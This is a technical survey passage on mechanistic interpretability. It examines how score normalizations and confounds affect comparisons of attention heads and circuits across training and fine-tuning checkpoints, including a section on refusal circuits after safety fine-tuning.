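*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks how versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters learn grammar during pretraining. It scores crosscoder features rather than attention heads. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. The Pythia checkpoints come after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, and were chosen partly because performance or activations changed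 a lot around the earlier ones.

The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" after "The octopi". The metric was the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, which is the usual logit difference with the sign reversed. It therefore avoids the saturation that affects a single log-probability. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the indirect effect (IE) of setting each feature to zero by averaging gradients over ten points, then compared checkpoints 1 and 2 with what they call the Relative Indirect Effect:

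$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(2)}|}{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(1)}|+|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i^{(2)}|}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature has equally large effects in both checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues assign features below 0.3 to the earlier checkpoint and features above 0.7 to the later one, and call the rest shared.

This score normalization divides by the feature's own total across the two checkpoints, so it doesn't remove a difference in overall scale between them. If every effect triples in the later checkpoint, a feature with equal effects goes from 0.5 to $3/(1+3)=0.75$. Every such feature then seems to belong to the later checkpoint, even though none has gained on the others:

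| RelIE before tripling | RelIE after tripling | Change of label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | earlier → shared |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | shared → later |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | shared → later |

Growth by a factor of 2.33 would be enough to move a feature from 0.5 to the cut-off of 0.7. Growth of this size is plausible early in pretraining. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy on the task rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%, so its logit differences almost certainly grew a lot. They could have kept growing after accuracy leveled off.

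Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens and assigned some features to the later checkpoint, including three with values of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88. If all effects had tripled between these checkpoints, correcting for that would lower the three values to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.71, and two of the features would count as shared.

The other features assigned to the later checkpoint had values of 1.00, but scale could have contributed to these values too. The method sets any average effect below 0.1 to zero, so a feature whose effect rises from 0.04 to 0.12 gets a value of 1.00 and seems absent from the earlier checkpoint. Without the cut-off, its value would be 0.75.

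The researchers checked RelIE by removing the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time. They divided the size of each feature's effect in the later checkpoint by its size in the earlier one, then compared the ranking of these ratios with the ranking by RelIE. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for an older measure based on the size of a feature's weights in the crosscoder.

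These results are good evidence that the gradient estimates track exact removal. They don't rule out a change of scale, because the check also uses ratios of raw effects. Tripling all effects in the later checkpoint would triple every ratio and leave the rank correlation unchanged.

The crosscoder's errors may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the smaller increases partly to the less trained models' higher original loss. Still, the features may miss more of what the last checkpoint does than of what the earlier ones do, and so understate its effects.

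A common factor would move all features in the same direction, so it can't explain why some features gained importance between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens while others lost it. A feature for words starting with "man", for example, had a RelIE of only 0.10. If effects generally grew, its relative decline was even steeper than this value indicates. The finding that models replace some features with others is therefore more reliable than the label on any one feature, especially one near the cut-off.

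Bayazit and colleagues also describe a shift from features for particular words or word endings to features for broader classes, such as plural nouns and prepositions. This finding depends partly on human descriptions of the features, which they acknowledge are subjective. In BLOOM, they counted how many of the ten most important features languages shared at each checkpoint. The overlap was highest at the last checkpoint, particularly among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Multiplying all effects in a checkpoint by the same number wouldn't change its top ten, unless the fixed cut-off of 0.1 had removed some of those features.

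### Changing heads and a stable algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) relied less on the size of the scores in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout pretraining. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance when the others carry activations from the corrupted prompt.

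Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. If the metric is a logit difference, multiplying all logits by the same number also doesn't change whether a circuit meets the 80% requirement, because the circuit's performance and the full model's change by the same factor. Tigges and colleagues used the logit difference for the Mary-and-John task and for a task about gendered pronouns. For subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task, which have several right and wrong answers, they used a difference in probability.

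The 80% requirement applies to the probability difference, so the share of the logit difference a circuit must keep depends on the model's confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the full model has a logit difference of 2, a circuit needs 1.42, or 71% of it, to keep 80% of the probability difference. If training triples the full model's logit difference to 6, the circuit needs only 2.18, or 36%. A smaller circuit could then pass the test even though the relative contributions of its parts hadn't changed.

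Circuit size sometimes fluctuated considerably during training, with no clear pattern. For the two probability-based tasks, some of these changes may reflect changes in the model's confidence. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.90 depending on the task.

Ranking also doesn't protect against changes in approximation error. If many connections have similar scores, a small change in the error can change which ones are included in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that the sets of components were generally more stable in larger models, but that the pronoun circuit could change substantially even late in training. Some of this turnover may come from components near the cut-off that never mattered much.

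The evidence that heads exchange roles is stronger, because it comes from tests of what individual heads do. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 started behaving as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9 had been the model's main "successor head", which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behavior near the end of training, just as L11H0 became better at it. A shared change in the scale of the logits would be unlikely to weaken one head while strengthening another.

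To test whether the overall algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the Mary-and-John task. They tested three steps, each of which passes information from one group of heads to the next or to the output. For each step, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the heads expected to do the step}}{\text{effect of disabling all heads that could affect the same target}}.$$

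Each ratio divides two changes in the same checkpoint's logit difference, so a factor common to both cancels. After the circuit had formed, the ratios were mostly above 50% and didn't shift dramatically in any of the models tested. They were above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads (which lower the logits of repeated words) act on the output.

The researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so these results show that the steps persisted, but not that the same heads performed them. Given the ratios, other heads could also be doing up to half of some steps. Tigges and colleagues caution that more complex tasks might allow more varied algorithms. They also note that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model can't yet do the task, generally mean little. Requiring a circuit to keep 80% of the model's performance is a weak test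 when that performance is close to zero.

### Testing the base model's circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues used a similar within-model ratio to study how fine-tuning improves a model's recall of which object is in which box. Their path score, the relative change in the probability of the right answer, shrinks as the output saturates, so comparing it between checkpoints would be risky. For example, if patching a path halves the logit difference between two possible answers from 2 to 1, the score is $-0.17$. If all logits are three times as large, the difference falls from 6 to 3 and the score is only $-0.045$.

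But their main result doesn't depend on comparing these scores. They used them to choose 90 heads in Llama-7B, then removed those that contributed little to accuracy, which left a circuit of 72 heads. They replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured how much accuracy remained. They then repeated this test in three fine-tuned models with exactly the same list of heads. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy:

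| Model | Full model | Circuit of 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B, trained on arithmetic without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of 72 heads had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the circuit's performance isn't just a result of its size. Each accuracy comes from 500 examples and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which makes Vicuna's small drop hard to distinguish from noise.

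A change in scale affects faithfulness less than a raw score because it affects both parts of the ratio. With accuracy as the metric, multiplying all logits by a positive number changes neither part because the top-ranked token stays the same. With the logit difference, both parts would grow by the same factor. For example, multiplying all logits by 1.5 would change 2.4/3.0 to 3.6/4.5, leaving faithfulness at 0.8.

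The ratio has other weaknesses. Replacing heads with their average output might do more damage in one checkpoint than in another. The test also leaves all the MLP layers in place, so they could account for some of the improvement. The 72-head circuit in Goat-7B is more accurate than the full Llama-7B model (0.73 against 0.66), but this test alone doesn't show whether the heads or the MLP layers improved.

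Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch. These circuits had 175 heads and included most of the original ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, which is plausible because the original 72 heads don't recover the full accuracy of either model. The count is less certain because, as they point out, path patching provides no clear threshold for how many heads to include.

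To find out which step had improved, they copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the "value fetcher" heads, which retrieve the object's name, raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy considerably.

This is direct evidence that the fine-tuned heads' outputs are more useful, even to the original model. Prakash and colleagues find it interesting that the outputs work in the base model at all, since fine-tuning could have changed their directions or norms. The result doesn't show whether the outputs contain better information or the same information at greater strength. Rescaling each copied output to the length of the one it replaces would help test this. If the improvement disappeared, a larger output would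 be the likely explanation.

### Sign changes in refusal circuits

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, each applied to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning to the training examples, and the third was ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

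The study first patched the residual stream at each layer, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Within the five layers with the largest effects, it scored each component by attribution patching, then ran exact activation patching on the MLP layers and the highest-ranked heads. The metric was the logit difference between the most probable refusal and compliance tokens, and the study divided each exact effect by the gap in this metric between the harmful and harmless prompts. Components with positive scores promote refusal, and those with negative scores suppress it.

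Nguyen and colleagues warn that a component's attribution score can have the opposite sign from its actual effect, yet they take sign flips in these scores across many components as evidence that training changed how MLP layers interact with refusal in a nonlinear way.

A change in curvature can flip the sign of the estimate. That would be a real change somewhere in the model, but the flip doesn't show that the component's effect changed. In the earlier example where $c$ sets the metric's curvature, the exact effect is always $-1$ but the estimate is $-(1+c)$, so moving $c$ from $-0.5$ to $-1.5$ flips the estimate from $-0.5$ to $+0.5$.

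The exact effects are better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, MLP layers near the top promote refusal after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, but after training with reasoning, the layer 31 MLP suppresses it, with an effect of $-0.36$. Approximation error can't explain this negative sign, but the metric might, because the models trained with reasoning write a block of reasoning before they answer, and the most probable refusal and compliance tokens may differ between checkpoints.

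Dividing by the gap between harmful and harmless prompts can also make a head seem weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of head 25, which suppresses refusal, was $-0.33$ after ordinary fine-tuning, $-0.20$ with reasoning and $-0.15$ with ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as the head's effect weakening. But the same raw effect would give both $-0.33$ and $-0.15$ if that gap were 2.2 times as large after ORPO as after ordinary fine-tuning.

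A larger gap is plausible because ORPO made refusals much more reliable. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, 34.3% of attacks succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after ORPO. Reporting the raw effects and the gaps separately would show whether the head had weakened or the rest of the model had widened the gap.

The researchers also report that importance shifted from attention heads to MLP layers in Llama. Their procedure may favor this result, because they run exact tests on the MLPs in the selected layers but only on the heads that attribution patching ranks highly. If attribution patching underestimates an important head in one checkpoint, that head never gets an exact test.

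Some rankings are much more stable than others. Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts 1,000 times and compared each new ranking of components with the original. For Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO, so small differences between the last two rankings mean little. In Llama, by contrast, head 25 in layer 30 was among the top five components in 98.2% of the resamples after ordinary fine-tuning.

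Even rerunning the same checkpoint can change the inputs to the comparison. Between two runs of the ORPO-trained Gemma on matched hardware and software, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. The researchers note that these switches can change the normalized effects.

### Findings that rest on size, ranking or causal tests

The table sorts the findings by the evidence they depend on. Some studies appear more than once because they combine several kinds of evidence.

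| Finding | Main evidence | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning raises activation intensity | Raw size | Unresolved: confidence or different text could explain the increase |
| A grammar feature belongs to the later checkpoint | Raw size, compared feature by feature | Weak near the cut-offs; the turnover of features is safer |
| A Llama head suppresses refusal less after ORPO | Size relative to the gap between prompts | Its relative effect fell, but its raw effect may not have |
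| Languages in BLOOM share more of their top features late in training | Ranking | Survives a common change in scale |
| The components of Pythia's circuits change during training | Ranking | Partly survives: approximation error could cause some turnover |
| The steps of Pythia's Mary-and-John circuit persist | Causal test, as a ratio within each checkpoint | Survives a common change in scale |
| Llama-7B's box-tracking circuit still works after fine-tuning | Causal test of a fixed list of heads | Survives, though extra heads also contribute |
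| The outputs of fine-tuned heads improve the original model | Causal test between checkpoints | Survives, but the improvement could come from larger outputs |

The fall in kurtosis after post-training doesn't fit exactly into any of these groups because kurtosis describes the shape of the distribution. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor can't explain the fall, but a change in the text could. The sign flips in attribution patching are evidence that a component's effect changed only if an exact test of that component confirms them.

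The two studies with the strongest causal tests, on Pythia and Llama-7B, both found that an existing mechanism largely persisted through further training. They covered fairly simple tasks, and neither tested online reinforcement learning. The claim that such training recruits new pathways could still be true. To test it, researchers would need to adapt the method of Prakash and colleagues by finding a circuit before reinforcement learning, then measuring how much of the later model's performance the same components can recover.

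## Which score normalizations make checkpoints comparable

Dividing every head's score by an overall quantity can cancel a change that scales all heads' scores equally, such as a larger unembedding. But that quantity comes from the same model, so training can change it too. Each normalization below removes some confounds, leaves others, and can hide a real change in a head. In the formulas, $s_h$ is the score of head $h$, and $M(x)$ and $M(x')$ are the metric's values on the clean and corrupted prompts.

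### Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts

The usual 0-to-1 rescaling is

$$\frac{s_h}{M(x)-M(x')}.$$

Dividing a head's score by the gap cancels any factor that multiplies every logit, because the factor affects both equally. The division doesn't correct for approximation error, or for a corrupted prompt that disturbs different information in each checkpoint. It can also hide a real improvement. If every head that supports the answer becomes twice as effective, the gap doubles too and no head's normalized score changes.

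de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used this rescaling to study how 13 models solve sums written in digits and in words. Their corrupted prompts swapped plus and minus signs. They rescaled the metric to 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the original, which let them average attribution patching scores and compare them across formats. The metric was the model's preference between its own two answers, so it also worked for models that were usually wrong. Two checkpoints may give different answers, though, and their scores would then measure different preferences. Using the same pair of answers in both checkpoints avoids this.

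de Varda and colleagues dropped prompt pairs for which the model gave the same answer twice. A gap can still be small when the answers differ, and small gaps cause trouble. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how far the share of the gap that a circuit recovers is from 1. For one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 0.267, but some larger circuits were off by about 80. Across prompts, the extreme values mostly came with gaps near zero. Before the division, the errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than on others.

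Averaging the effects and the gaps separately before dividing greatly reduces the problem. Suppose a head has an effect of 1 on a prompt with a gap of 4, and an effect of 0.1 on a prompt with a gap of 0.1. The average of the two ratios is 0.63, while the total effect divided by the total gap is 0.27. If the second gap shrinks to 0.05, the average ratio rises to 1.13 but the ratio of totals stays at 0.27. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of totals for judging circuits, and the same reasoning applies to heads.

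### Shares of a total

A head's share of the total is $s_h/\sum_k s_k$, where the sum covers all components. Dividing by the total also removes any factor common to all the scores. With DLA, the total is the logit difference apart from bias terms, so a share of 0.3 seems to mean that the head supplies 30% of the model's preference.

That reading fails when components oppose each other. In the two-head example, the DLA scores of 0.6 and −0.8 sum to −0.2, so head A's share is −3 and head B's is 4. Head A has a negative share even though it supports "Mary". If head A's score stays at 0.6, its share becomes −6 when head B's score is −0.7 and 6 when head B's score is −0.5. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, so opposing heads also occur in the standard task.

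Dividing by the sum of absolute scores, $s_h/\sum_k|s_k|$, keeps every value between −1 and 1. The two heads then get 0.43 and −0.57. A factor common to all scores still cancels, but noise from unimportant heads now increases the denominator. Suppose one head in GPT-2 small has a score of 1.0, and the other 143 have no real effect but their scores average 0.01 in absolute value because of sampling noise. The important head's share is 0.41. With four times as many prompts, the noise halves and the share rises to 0.58. Researchers should therefore score both checkpoints on the same number of prompts.

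Wu and colleagues found that, within one model, the top edges held a larger share of the absolute score on prompts where the model responded more strongly, with a larger gap. They didn't test whether this holds between checkpoints, but if it does, the top heads' shares would tend to rise whenever training widened the gap.

Neither kind of share changes when a head's effect and the total both truly double. For example, a name mover's DLA might rise from 2 to 4 because the head attends twice as much to "Mary", while improvements in other heads help raise the total from 4 to 8. The name mover's share is 0.5 before and after.

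### Ranks and z-scores

Ranks keep only the order of the scores, so they remove a common factor and any compression that preserves the order. They don't correct approximation error, as with L4H11 in GPT-2 small. They also don't correct the problem with raw gradient norms, which Kim could put in any order.

Ranks also hide changes in the size of scores. If the top head's score rises from 2 to 5 while the second head's stays at 1, both keep their places. But near the bottom of the list, tiny changes in score can move a head many places. A rank correlation over all components gives those movements as much weight as movements among the few important heads.

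Even within one model, rankings vary with the prompts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B on addition problems for each of the 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Sun linked combinations whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher, which produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number fell in a different family from problems with a longer second number. Changing the lengths of the numbers can therefore push the rank correlation below 0.6 without any training.

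Lists of top-ranked components also need a chance baseline. de Varda and colleagues compared the top 1% of MLP units for sums in digits with the top 1% for sums in words. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either list. The average was 0.145 for English and 0.069 for Italian. Both are well above the index of about 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1%, though they would look small without that baseline.

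A z-score compares a head with a null set, a group of heads that the researcher believes have no role in the task:

$$z_h=\frac{s_h-m_0}{d_0},$$

where $m_0$ and $d_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the null heads' scores. This removes a common factor and also a constant added to every score. Because the null set excludes the important heads, a strong head can't raise the threshold for the others, as it can when researchers use the standard deviation over all heads. Circuit-Diff's null floor is a similar idea, with control prompts in place of null heads.

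The null heads can change between checkpoints, which makes z-scores harder to compare. If the null scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a head with a score of 1.0 has a z-score of 20. If training doubles that standard deviation and the head's effect stays the same, its z-score falls to 10. The null heads may have become noisier, or the model may have started to use some of them. Researchers should choose the null heads before scoring the second checkpoint, use the same ones for both checkpoints, and report $d_0$ for each checkpoint.

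### Reference patches and shared readouts

Instead of the gap between prompts, one can divide by the effect of a larger intervention in the same checkpoint:

$$\frac{s_h}{\text{effect of patching the whole state}}.$$

The "whole state" is the full residual stream vector at a chosen position, in one or more layers. Dividing a head's patching effect by the effect of patching the whole state cancels changes in scale after the patched layer that affect the head and the rest of the state equally, so the normalized score would not show a general strengthening of the later layers. The division does not cancel differences in where the model keeps the information. If training moves some of it to another position, the effect of patching the whole state shrinks and an unchanged head appears stronger.

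*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used a reference of this kind to study steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The tasks were converting verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The clean prompts contained correct examples, and the corrupted prompts contained the same examples with the answers shuffled. To compute the reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's vector with its clean value at the chosen layer and every later layer. If the answer is a single token, this reference equals the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, because the last replacement determines the output.

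The reference patch raised the right answer's log-probability, relative to the alternative, by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The steering vector produced 54% of this gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, or about 2.40 and 2.18 nats. Steering therefore achieved a larger share of the available gain in Llama but moved the output further in Qwen.

The choice of layers matters even more. When Shih and colleagues replaced the vector at only one layer, the effect was 0.014 of the full reference in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. Dividing by the effect of that single-layer patch would turn the steering effects into about 39 and −55. A reference patch is useful only if its effect is large in both checkpoints. Its effect isn't an upper limit, so normalized scores can exceed 1.

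Using the same readout for both checkpoints changes how the score is computed, rather than dividing the score afterward. With the old checkpoint's readout $\rho_0$, a head whose new output is $C_1$ scores $C_1\cdot\rho_0$. If the two checkpoints use the same coordinates, this removes the effect of changes in the readout, but it can also hide a real gain in the head's influence that comes from a change in how the model uses that output.

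### How the choice determines the question

In the next table, head X adds 2 to the logit difference before training, and all other components together add 2. The final normalization scale stays fixed, and the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is zero, so dividing by the gap gives the same result as taking a share of the total.

| What training did | Raw DLA of X | Share of the total | Rank | New output with the old readout |
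|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubled the unembedding | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubled every component's output toward the answer | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| Doubled only X's output | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| Halved every other component's output | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

The raw score, the share and the old readout together separate all five cases, but no single column does. Raw scores measure absolute strength, shares measure a head's relative role, and ranks show order. In the last row, X's share rises although X does exactly what it did before. The rise correctly shows that the model relies more on X compared with other components, but it would be misleading as evidence that X improved. Since the choice of normalization determines which question the comparison addresses, it's best to make it before seeing the results.

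### Checking whether scores add up

With the normalization scale held fixed, the DLA scores of all heads, MLP layers and embeddings should sum to the logit difference, apart from bias terms. Checking this takes almost no computation and can reveal mistakes. In the two-head example, the scores sum to $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, which matches the logit difference. Leaving out the normalization scale gives $3-4=-1$. In the rewritten copy with unequal gains, leaving out the gain gives $1.2-0.4=0.8$. The check can't detect a constant that has moved from a head to a bias, because the move doesn't change the overall sum.

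Attribution patching scores may not sum to the total change in the metric. When both heads in the example flip their outputs, the logit difference goes from −0.2 to 0.2, a change of 0.4, but the attribution patching scores are −1.344 and 1.344, which sum to zero. The exact activation patching scores, −1.2 and 1.6, sum to 0.4, but only because flipping either output leaves the stream's length unchanged. Exact scores don't always sum to the total change either, for example when two heads are redundant. For exact patching, a mismatch therefore measures how much the components interact and doesn't indicate an error.

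Methods that follow the model along a path from one prompt to the other can restore additivity. The scores are summed over a full cut, which is a set of edges that carries everything the output depends on and counts each contribution once. Integrated gradients sum to the change in the metric if all activations in the cut move together in straight lines between their values on the two prompts. EAP-IG instead moves the input embeddings in a straight line, so the activations inside the model can move unevenly, and its average gradient does not account for this.

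Wu and colleagues give an example with two branches whose outputs add up. On the first branch, the activation moves by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, and the metric's slope during these three equally long stages is 1, 0 and 1. The branch's true contribution is

$$\tfrac13\cdot1+1\cdot0+\tfrac13\cdot1=\tfrac23.$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets 10/9. The second branch moves evenly, so its score equals its true contribution of 1. The EAP-IG scores therefore sum to 19/9 when the metric changes by 5/3, and they rank the first branch above the second although it contributes less. (These values restore a factor of one third that the published calculation leaves out of both scores.)

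Their alternative, conductance, multiplies each stage's slope by the movement in that stage, which gives the correct 2/3. Its scores sum to the change in the metric over any full cut if the steps are small enough. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps, far more than the usual five for EAP-IG. Across four models, their conductance-based method found circuits that were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable. It wasn't consistently better at finding circuits that reproduce the full model's behavior. Additivity is therefore a useful check on the total, but it doesn't guarantee that each score predicts the effect of removing that component.

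### How far scores move within one model

Scores also vary with the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact scores for individual edges in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For scores computed with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

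Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation across prompts of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. If a researcher scores two checkpoints on separate sets of 100 prompts, a difference of less than about 14% is within the 95% range expected from chance alone. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, this limit is about 28%. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints cancels much of the variation. If a head's scores in the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the 14% limit falls to about 6%.

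The noise is more damaging when researchers turn scores into a list of important edges. Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version by resampling the prompts with replacement 100 times and rerunning EAP-IG on each sample. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges, so sampling noise alone could explain a report that 28% of a circuit's edges changed during fine-tuning.

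This figure may be too pessimistic for some comparisons. The average index was 0.790 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.799 for circuits from paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. Some circuits were also very small. For the Mary-and-John task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits from different settings had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which is much harder for very small circuits to achieve.

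Whole heads and MLP layers rank highly more consistently across prompts than single MLP neurons do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured the share that appeared for at least half the prompts. For heads and MLP layers, the median share was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for single MLP neurons. Requiring a head or MLP layer to appear for every prompt lowered the EAP-IG average to 38.5%.

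The high figures partly reflect how few MLP layers there are. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% contains 24 components. On addition problems, an average of 23.7 of them were MLP layers and only 0.3 were heads. The top 10% can therefore be almost identical in two checkpoints even if the heads have changed completely. Researchers comparing heads should rank them only against other heads.

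The amount of noise can change during training. Li and Subramani found that components in OLMo-2-1B recurred most consistently within the first 32 billion training tokens and less consistently over the rest of pretraining. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference in stability between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Measuring the noise in both checkpoints avoids assuming that it stayed the same.

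The choice of attribution method can affect a circuit more than the choice of prompts. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. We would therefore learn very little about training by comparing an EAP-IG score from one checkpoint with a RelP score from another.

Prompt wording also affects which circuit is found. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that subject–verb agreement prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues report stability under paraphrasing, but their test averaged over whole datasets and didn't cover this task, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. A checkpoint comparison should use the same mix of templates in both models and report results for each template.

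### A test sequence

The following order puts the cheap checks first. The reason for each step comes with it.

1. **Center and fold the weights of both checkpoints with the same settings.** This removes arbitrary differences in how the weights represent the model. Check that each processed copy still gives the original output probabilities and that the DLA scores add up.

2. **Use the logit difference between two fixed tokens.** Single-logit scores are partly arbitrary, and probability-based scores depend on the model's confidence. Use the same clean and corrupted prompts for both checkpoints.

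3. **Report raw and normalized scores together.** Readers can then tell whether a share changed because of the head or because of the total. The report should also give the divisor and the normalization scale $\sigma(r)$ for each checkpoint. To get an interval for the change, resample the prompts but keep each prompt's two scores together. Shih and colleagues used paired resampling of this kind for their 64 prompts per model.

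4. **Run exact patching on a sample of heads in both checkpoints.** Gradient estimates may have become more or less accurate. The sample should include the heads with the largest changes, any that the reliability score flags in either checkpoint, and some chosen at random. de Varda and colleagues ran exact patching in all 13 of their models, with random units as a control. The exact results and the attribution scores differed in how well they predicted correct answers, but the two sets of correlations agreed fairly well across models and formats ($r=0.74$).

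5. **Add a placebo checkpoint.** This is a copy of the earlier checkpoint that gets further training on its original data, with the same number of steps, learning rate schedule and trainable weights as the real fine-tuning. Any further training can move scores, even if it teaches nothing new about the task. Suppose a head's score is 2.0 before fine-tuning, 3.0 after it and 2.7 in the placebo. Only 0.3 of the increase is then specific to the fine-tuning data. Several placebo runs with different random seeds would show whether even that is unusual.

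6. **Confirm the result by ablation.** Disable the heads in both checkpoints and measure the effect on the task, both one at a time and together, since backup heads can compensate for a single loss. Compare this with disabling random heads and with disabling heads that matter for another task.

The fine-tuned controls in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* work much like a placebo. The GPT-2 small control's loss fell from 3.101 to 3.013 on OpenWebText but rose slightly on the unfiltered Pile, from 2.845 to 2.851. OpenWebText stood in for GPT-2's training text, and most placebo checkpoints will need a similar substitute because few developers release their training data. The less the substitute resembles the original data, the more the placebo measures adaptation to new text.

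Li and Subramani's results show why ablating a task's circuit should be compared with ablating other tasks' circuits. Disabling a task's EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP layers usually hurt accuracy far more than disabling the same number and type of randomly chosen components. But it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Many of the selected components were apparently important for nearly every task. Replacing the components' outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

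A researcher who can complete only some of these steps should claim only what those steps support. Steps 1 to 3 can support a claim that a head's score changed by more than sampling noise. A claim about the head's causal effect also needs step 4, and a claim that the fine-tuning data caused the change needs step 5. The table lists the main confounds, a remedy for each, and what the remedy assumes.

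| Confound | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training multiplied all logits | Divide by the gap or by a reference patch | The divisor is far from zero, and its own change is not the subject |
| The unembedding or final gains changed | Use a shared readout | Both checkpoints use the same coordinates |
| The final normalization scale changed | Record $\sigma(r)$ and report it separately | The measurement is at the answer position, on the same prompts |
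| Every token's logit shifted equally | Use a logit difference | The two tokens are the relevant answers in both checkpoints |
| A constant moved between a head and a bias | Fold the value biases, or compare clean and corrupted outputs | Both checkpoints get the same processing |
| The gradient estimate became more or less accurate | Run exact patching in both checkpoints | The sampled heads represent the others |
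| Later layers respond more strongly | Compare the head's own output | Both checkpoints use the same coordinates |
| The corrupted prompt disturbs one checkpoint more | Try several corruptions and report each gap | The corruptions cover the information the head carries |
| The choice of prompts affects the scores | Use the same prompts and paired resampling | The prompts represent the task |
| Any further training moves the scores | Compare with a placebo checkpoint | The placebo data resemble the original data |
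| Backup heads hide a head's effect | Disable the heads together | The researcher has found the backup heads |
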